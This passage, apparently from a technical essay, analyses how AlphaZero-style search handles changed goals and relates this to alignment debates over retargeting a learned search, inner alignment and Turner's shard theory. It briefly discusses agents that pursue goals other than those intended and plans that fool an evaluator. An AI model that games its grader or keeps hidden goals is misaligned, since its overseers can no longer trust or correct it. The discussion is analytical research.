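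Danihelka and colleagues prove that the move chosen is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy network's prior, if the examined moves' values are correct. Examining only the most probable moves doesn't guarantee this. In their counterexample, three moves have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. A program that examines only the two most probable moves always scores 0, while drawing a move from the prior scores 0.2 on average. Sampling two moves from the prior without replacement includes the third move 49% of the time.

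This guarantee is weak after the goal changes. In the example with 30 moves, a move drawn from the old prior is worth 0.498 on average under the new goal. A program that always played A would score 0.5 and satisfy the guarantee without ever finding B. If the values still reflect the old goal, the guarantee applies only to value under that goal.

Sampling also still follows the old prior. In the example, A is almost certain to be in a sample of 16. The other 29 moves are equally likely to fill the remaining 15 places, so B has a 52% chance. This is much better than needing 162,000 simulations, but it depends on the old prior giving the alternatives equal probability. If 16 moves had priors of about 0.062 each and the other 14, including B, had 0.001, B's chance would fall to about 5%. More simulations don't help a move outside the sample, because the program ignores it for the rest of that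 search.

The random numbers therefore matter more under a new goal than under the old one. When Danihelka and colleagues tested their trained program on 9 by 9 Go, they set the numbers to zero, so it examined the moves with the highest priors. This did no harm while the goal stayed the same. Under a new goal, setting them to zero would exclude any move the old network ranked below its top 16, however large the search budget.

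The benefits were measured in training for a fixed goal. On 9 by 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded the originals on full-sized Go and chess. *PolarZero* (Hong, Rini and Barletta, 2025) uses Gumbel AlphaZero to design parts of error-correcting codes.

Ordinary Gumbel MuZero changes how moves are selected only at the root and uses PUCT below it, so low priors on later moves in a plan cause the same delays as before. The full version also replaces PUCT below the root with a rule that gives untried moves the position's estimated average value instead of the value of a loss, and visits moves in proportion to an improved policy. If the moves examined so far are about as good as that average, a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit within roughly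 1,000 simulations.

### Keeping the prior on purpose

In some applications, the prior represents part of what the programmer wants. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but still play like people. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, they used networks that imitate human moves as the prior and penalized the search for departing from it, which made staying close to the prior part of the goal.

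The chess and Go experiments used ordinary PUCT with only 50 simulations and adjusted *c*. The chess experiments used Maia, a family of networks that imitate online players of particular ratings. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human's move.

| Players predicted | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
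| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A little search improves the predictions of human moves, presumably because people also look ahead. The best constant is lower for stronger chess players, who are more sensitive to small differences in value. As *c* grows, the results approach those of the network without search, as expected from the arithmetic above. Search also made the programs much stronger. Over 1,000 games per setting, some versions won more than 90% of their games against the network alone while still predicting human moves better than it did.

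Jacob and colleagues also studied Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once and ordinary tree search doesn't apply. There each simulated player maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where *u* is the expected score, π is the player's policy and τ is the policy that imitates humans. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and also predicted human moves better. A prior can therefore improve play even when its weight is small, if the other players resemble the people it imitates. The search-contempt method for odds chess keeps the opponent's prior for a similar reason.

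These programs could not easily adapt to a goal that requires unusual moves. In Diplomacy, the search considered at most 30 actions per player, all sampled from the imitator, so it could not choose an action outside that sample, whatever its value.

### Combining old values with a new search

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, keep the old network out of the search tree. Their method, PA-MCTS, runs UCT with random playouts in an up-to-date simulator. Only when the search has finished does it combine the new average value *G* of each action with the old network's value *Q*<sub>old</sub>:

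$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,G(a)$$

The old network can't keep this search from considering an action. In the earlier must-win chess example, the drawing move had an old value of 0 and a new value of −1, while playing on had an old value of −0.30 and a new value of −0.40. If the search finds the new values, the program plays on whenever α is below two thirds. The old prior of 0.95 for the drawing move has no effect.

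Pettet and colleagues changed how the environment behaves and left its goal alone. They prove that the method picks the best action if

$$\alpha\,\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\delta \le \frac{\psi}{2}$$

where ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search's values, and ψ is the gap between the best action and the next best. They also bound ε by the amount of change in the environment, but this bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.4 on their scale and rewards of at most 1 per step, it allows an error of 3,960, although no total could exceed 100.

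They then replace ψ with an upper limit calculated from the old values, which doesn't preserve the guarantee. With α = 1, their revised condition always holds, so it would imply that the old values always pick the best action, which their experiments contradict.

The table gives average scores from some of those experiments. The old policy is a network that learned action values in the original environment and uses no search.

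| Test | Old policy | UCT search | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, unchanged | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity five times normal | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole 12 times heavier | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen Lake, very slippery | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff Walking, slightly slippery | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Lunar Lander, strong wind | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

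The combination was clearly better than either part under high gravity. In Cliff Walking and Lunar Lander it only matched the better part, so the benefit there came from choosing the right α. Pettet and colleagues choose it by trying several values in the new simulator with a small number of simulations, which took 80 seconds in Cart Pole.

AlphaZero's low scores may be partly due to its settings. Pettet and colleagues report an exploration constant of 50 for both searches. If they also used it on Frozen Lake, where the score is at most 1, AlphaZero's visits would have followed the old prior almost completely. AlphaZero's scores there were indeed close to the old policy's.

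One could choose α for a new goal in the same way, using the new score. If the old values are misleading, the best α will be near zero, leaving a UCT search with random playouts. This is workable with four actions and a short task, but in chess the search would lose most of the depth that AlphaZero gets from its prior.

### When fine-tuning is cheaper

All these methods add work to every search, whereas fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once. In Cart Pole, an average run of PA-MCTS with 100 simulations took 49 seconds, while updating the existing action-value network took 430 seconds and updating AlphaZero took 31,800. By these figures, retraining the action-value network saves time after about nine runs, and retraining AlphaZero after about 650, not counting the time the retrained programs need to act. Pettet and colleagues designed PA-MCTS for the period before retraining is complete,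 when services such as ambulance dispatch can't wait to make decisions.

For the position with 30 moves, suppose fine-tuning takes 100,000 games, the low end of what the odds-chess networks needed. At 80 moves per game and 800 simulations per move, that is 6.4 billion simulations. If 10% mixing requires 18,700 simulations per move and the fine-tuned program needs only 800, fine-tuning will have saved as many simulations as it used after about 360,000 moves, or 9,000 games. If the usual plan needs two unfamiliar moves, mixing requires about two million simulations per move, and fine-tuning reaches that point after only about 80 games.

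Weakening the prior is better for a single game, for a goal that changes often, or when one unfamiliar move is enough. Fine-tuning is better for a goal that will stay in use, especially when the value estimates need retraining anyway.

Fine-tuning can still fail if the searches run during it never try the needed move, because AlphaZero's training target for an untried move is zero. Gumbel MuZero's training target mostly avoids this problem by assigning untried moves the position's estimated average value. If the move that was tried turns out to be about average, the needed move's prior stays roughly the same, and a later search may sample it.

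## Can an agent's goals be separated from its planning?

Fine-tuning changes the policy prior and the value estimates together, so its success doesn't show whether changing the goal alone would have been enough. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have debated this question in general terms. If an agent plans equally well for any goal, someone who finds the part that holds the goal could replace a bad goal with a good one. But if training for a goal also shapes which plans the agent comes up with, some of the old behaviour would survive the replacement. AlphaZero-style programs are a useful test case because their scoring, search rule and prior are separate parts whose effects one can calculate.

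### The proposal to retarget the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, made the best-known case for replacing a system's goal directly, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what a neural network computes internally, to find the system's own concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends. They would then find the part of the system that searches for plans and rewire it to take that concept as its target.

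Retargeting a trained system's search requires the system to have a suitable concept to use as the target, and training to have produced a general-purpose search that accepts different targets. Wentworth argues that if both assumptions hold, the method eliminates the "inner alignment" problem, that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Someone still has to choose the right target, and he doubts the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He adds that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

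His follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. Such a search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to be fast enough. The proposal's third premise is therefore that these heuristics depend mostly on the environment and little on the goal.

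Some heuristics take the goal as an input, so they still work when it changes. For example, a planner looking for a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination as a guide. On an 8 by 8 grid, the distance from the top left square to the bottom right one is about 9.9 squares. If the destination moves to the top right, the same formula gives 7, and the planner needs no new training. AlphaZero's prior is also a heuristic, but its network has no input for the goal, so it gives the same recommendations after the goal changes. KataGo's network is in between, because it takes komi (the points White gets as compensation for moving second) as an input and can adjust its recommendations when komi changes.

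Wentworth expects training to favour a search with a goal input because planners solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and can use the same procedure for both if the destination is an input. This argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero. Its search also breaks a position into smaller problems, but they all have the same goal of getting the best result from that position, with the sign reversed for the opponent, so nothing in its training rewards the ability to take a different goal.

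Variety in training should matter for the same reason. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis argued that the world directly pressures agents to become general, because they keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorised a response. AlphaZero constantly met new positions but always had the same goal, so its prior is weak evidence about the heuristics of a system that had to pursue thousands of different goals.

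### The objection that most of the work is in proposing plans

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different problem in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A system that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the outcome then depends mostly on how it generated those plans, so changing how it compares them would not necessarily help.

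This describes AlphaZero well, because a short search never tries moves with very low priors, even if they would score well under the new goal.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate new heuristics for a new goal, such as straight-line distance in a maze. The two then realized that Wentworth had been imagining a system with a search routine that it calls repeatedly with different subgoals, while Shah had been imagining a system that is, as a whole, a search for one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep the fixed-goal system general, because heuristics specific to its goal would make it more efficient. For his own design, Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call, so that the routine could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that retargeting might work on Wentworth's design, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained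 on.

AlphaZero has the second design, and its heuristics became specific to its goal, as Shah predicted. This doesn't settle what would happen with the first design, which no game-playing program in this field has.

Another commenter imagined giving the chess engine Stockfish a goal other than winning, such as having as many pawns as possible. (The commenter's version, to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, would be trivial, since each side starts with eight and can't gain any.) Stockfish's rules for judging which moves are likely to win would be no use, and someone would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected such heuristics to multiply a search's speed, so that a general search without them could not compete, and thought that finding new ones would take a separate learning process.

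The calculations for PUCT also show that the required computation multiplies. But the separate learning process can build on earlier training. The odds-chess networks needed far fewer games than training from scratch would have, so much of what the ordinary network had learned about chess was evidently still useful.

A third commenter replied that a retargeted system could pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough if it faced little competition from other AI systems. The person who raised the Stockfish example thought the gap would be too large for that, even under moderate competition. Both accept that the system would lose some competence, but they disagree about how much it could lose and still do well enough.

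### Why AlphaGo needs a network that only recommends moves

The same issue came up in an online discussion of AlphaGo. A reader of the 2016 paper had thought of the program as a consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions by their expected results. The value network and the rollouts estimate those results, while the policy network only recommends moves that resemble those of strong players. The reader didn't understand why adding the policy network made the program so much stronger, and wondered whether the network merely saved time, made up for errors in the value network, or showed that choosing by consequences can't work against an opponent.

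The policy network is useful partly because it saves time. An empty Go board has 361 legal moves. To rank them with the value network, the program would have to evaluate 361 positions, while the policy network ranks them all in one pass. With 1,600 evaluations, the program could rank the moves in only four such positions.

Others in the discussion pointed out that the moves worth searching can differ from the moves worth playing. Suppose a player's best move so far is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quiet alternative is known to be worth 0.48. A sacrifice has a 10% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 90% chance of being worth 0.1, for an average of 0.18. Without further search, the quiet move is a much better choice than the sacrifice. But examining the quiet move can't improve the player's choice, because it is already known to be worth less than 0.5. Examining the sacrifice has a 10%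 chance of revealing an improvement of 0.4, for an average gain of 0.04.

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves, which happen to be a good guide to what deserves attention, but it did not learn to estimate this gain. The visit counts that later programs learned to predict come closer, but they too measure how the search divided its time rather than how much it gained from each move. DeepMind found that the network trained to win played better but guided the search less well, which is further evidence that playing well and guiding a search are different tasks.

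AlphaGo can choose moves by their consequences and still need something to recommend which moves to examine. It can't calculate the consequences of every move, and working out in advance which calculations will be useful would require another search with the same problem. Any planner with limited time needs some quicker way to choose what to examine, whatever its goal.

However, whether a recommendation is good depends on the goal. If the player in the example needs only a draw and the best move found so far guarantees one, the player gains nothing by examining the sacrifice. A recommender trained on such situations would learn to leave the sacrifice out, and would keep leaving it out after the player's goal changed to winning.

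### Turner's view that values steer the planning

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, defines goals differently. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), he describes a value as an influence on decisions that, in some range of situations, favours actions and plans leading to a certain result. He calls these influences "shards". A person who values candy may have thousands of small dispositions, such as grabbing candy on sight or planning to get some when hungry, and would still value candy after losing one of them. None of these dispositions has to score whole plans, so Turner considers it a type error, taken literally, to speak of maximising a value.

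On this view, an agent's values influence both which plans it considers next and which it accepts. Turner illustrates this with a short program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, and a learned generator proposes five changes to it. The agent predicts the consequences of each and adopts the first that leads to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement or finishes carrying out the plan. If the generator never proposes a certain kind of change, the agent never adopts it, even if it would lead to many more diamonds.

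Turner's main concern is safety. An agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score will tend to find plans that the scoring overrates. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whether his mother would judge him to be working hard. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, while the first has a reason to avoid plans that would fool his own judgement, because they would lead to less work. Turner expects agents that can think about their own thinking to deliberately avoid such plans.

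MuZero partly supports this argument, since its prior keeps the search away from unfamiliar moves that its learned model overrates. But the prior for these moves is low because earlier searches seldom visited them, whereas Turner's reflective agent would avoid them on purpose. MuZero's prior therefore keeps the search away from good unfamiliar moves too.

AlphaZero's policy prior is a value by Turner's definition, because it influences decisions in favour of a certain result. In the must-win example, it gives 0.95 of the probability to a move that forces a draw. By Wentworth's definition, the goal is whatever the search takes as its target, and the prior is a heuristic. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two accounts also lead to different expectations when someone changes the target. The planner should start working towards the new target on Wentworth's account, whereas on Turner's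 the old influences should continue to shape its plans wherever they were strong.

A comment on Turner's post objects that his description fits immature agents. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where he studies alone and his grandmother never disciplines him. His classroom habits no longer apply, but he can notice that they all served hard work, adopt hard work as an explicit goal, and plan how to avoid the island's distractions. The commenter expects a sufficiently capable AI to combine its values into a single explicit goal in the same way. Another commenter replies that the child's existing dispositions must already have led him to adopt the goal, so making it explicit does not free him from them.

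AlphaZero cannot work out what its own prior is for, so a programmer has to specify the new goal and supply values for it. Once the search has those values, further training can bring the prior into line with them, at least for moves that the search tries. The explicit goal then changes the prior, as the first commenter expects, but the old prior determines which moves the search tries at first, as the second would point out.

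### What AlphaZero-style programs show about the dispute

Several results suggest that an agent's goals can be separated from its planning. PUCT's penalty for departing from the prior shrinks as the number of simulations grows. A programmer can also change the scoring without changing the search rule or the network's weights, as the settings of Lc0 and KataGo show.

The main arguments against separating goals from planning are practical. Every real search has a limited budget. The prior was learned from searches for the old goal, so the moves it leaves out are often ones that looked bad under that goal. A plan that needs several of these moves in a row can be too hard for any realistic search to find.

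Someone who believes that goals and planning are separable can reply that the retargeted program has only become a worse planner. The prior assigns no value to any outcome, and the program would play the better move if it found it. But the mistakes caused by an old prior tend to serve the old goal, whereas a program that is weak for other reasons makes mistakes of all kinds. From a handful of games, an observer could easily conclude that the program still has the old goal.

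At a given search budget, PUCT's visit counts approximately maximise value under the new goal minus a penalty for departing from the prior. A programmer who wanted the program to keep playing in its old style would deliberately use a similar formula, as Jacob and colleagues did to make their Diplomacy program play like humans. Their penalty has a fixed weight. With their weight of 0.1 and the values from the A/B example, the policy that maximises their formula would play B only about 36% of the time, even with unlimited search. PUCT's penalty shrinks as the search continues, so B's share approaches 100%.

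### Telling a worse planner from a second goal

One way to tell the two apart is therefore to increase the search budget. In the A/B position, suppose the new goal makes A worth 0.5 and B worth 0.9. One program keeps the old prior, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, but uses only the new values. A second program gives both moves a prior of 0.5 but scores each by averaging its values under the new and old goals. If the old values are 0.7 for A and 0.25 for B, the averages are 0.6 and 0.575.

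| Test | Old prior, new goal only | Even prior, mixture of both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 800 simulations | plays A | plays A |
| 4,000 simulations | plays B | plays A |
| 800 simulations, B's value under the new goal raised to 1 | plays A | plays B |
| 800 simulations, starting with one forced visit to B | plays B | plays A |

With 800 simulations, the two programs make the same move. A larger budget changes the first program's choice because its search then examines B. Raising B's value instead changes only the second program's choice, because that program has already examined B and now rates the mixture higher. The first program hasn't examined B, so the higher value doesn't affect its choice.

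The most direct test is to force each program to visit B. After that visit, the first program gives B more than 700 of its 800 simulations, while the second gets no new information. A similar test for people is to suggest the option and see whether they take it.

A real program could have both an old prior and a mixed goal. Its mistakes under the new goal should then become rarer as the search gets larger but never disappear, so it helps to measure their frequency at several search sizes. Lc0 would be convenient to test, with draws counted as losses, because even a 100,000-node search takes only about four seconds on a laptop graphics card.

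Results like these need careful interpretation because mistakes can persist for other reasons. In the maze with moved gaps, standard AlphaZero behaved as if its goal favored the squares near the old gap, but its goal had never changed and it was only overestimating their value. Errors in a learned model can also mislead a long search as much as a short one. At queen odds, Lc0 played worse with more search because its search assumed too strong an opponent.

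A better test of whether an agent has a second goal is whether its mistake persists after the search has reached the end of both plans. When the maze agent's search was kept from going in circles, it reached the destination and began to favour the new route, because the true outcome corrected the old estimates. A program that still included the old goal when scoring finished games would not change its choice, because it would score those endings the old way too. By this test, a second goal has to be part of the scoring, so neither the prior nor a wrong estimate counts as one.

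This test is often impractical in chess, where a search from the middle of the game rarely reaches the end. The budget test is also impractical if a plan needs 10^18 simulations, because no experiment can run enough of them to show the mistake disappearing. The researcher can instead play the first unfamiliar move for the program and search from there. In the earlier plan of B followed by D, a program that starts after B needs only a few thousand simulations to play D. If it plays D from there but never plays B from the original position, this is probably because the whole plan is hard to find.

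For someone deciding whether to use a retargeted system, the distinction between a planning failure and a wrong goal may matter less than how the system performs with the search budget it will have. A program that can't find the necessary moves within its time limit fails at the new goal even if it has no other goal. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because a larger budget or a better prior will fix a planning failure but will make a program with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

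### When the search itself is learned

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search, so the first two steps of Wentworth's proposal, finding the target and finding the search, are trivial, and anyone with the code can carry out the third. The old prior causes difficulties even in this favourable case, so better interpretability tools alone would not remove them. However, a learned search might be easier to retarget in one respect, if training on many goals had given it heuristics that adapt to the target.

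Wentworth's proposal concerns search that a network has learned, and it is unclear how often networks learn to search. In the discussion of general-purpose search, Ivan Vendrov questioned part of the argument that training should produce it. He said that reusing a procedure on smaller and smaller problems is natural for recurrent networks, which can apply the same layers repeatedly, but not for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. He still thought that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect learned search, and said the post had changed his mind substantially.

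Strong play doesn't show that a network searches internally. AlphaGo Zero's network played well without tree search, but it might have done so by looking ahead within its layers, recognising patterns, or both. Recognising patterns doesn't help in some games. In a game proposed in a forum discussion, two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. A search from the start needs to check only 1,024 endings, but a network would find no useful regularity to learn. Chess and Go contain many regularities, so a network can play them well with much less search.

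Researchers would also have to recognise such a search if they found one. *Searching for Search* (2022) acknowledges that very little is known about which algorithms neural networks learn, and that the meaning of "search" becomes unclear on closer inspection. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Look-ahead is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of search Wentworth describes, because a network trained only to win chess games could represent its next few moves without representing winning as a target that someone could replace.

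To show that the goal can be replaced, researchers would have to change something inside the network and find that it then plans well for a different goal. The most informative positions would be those where the new goal requires moves that the old one discouraged, since in other positions the network could succeed by playing as it did before. If it failed, they would also want to test whether more computation helped. An ordinary feedforward network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so this test would require either a recurrent network that can take extra steps before it answers or an added external search, whose results would depend partly on code that programmers wrote.
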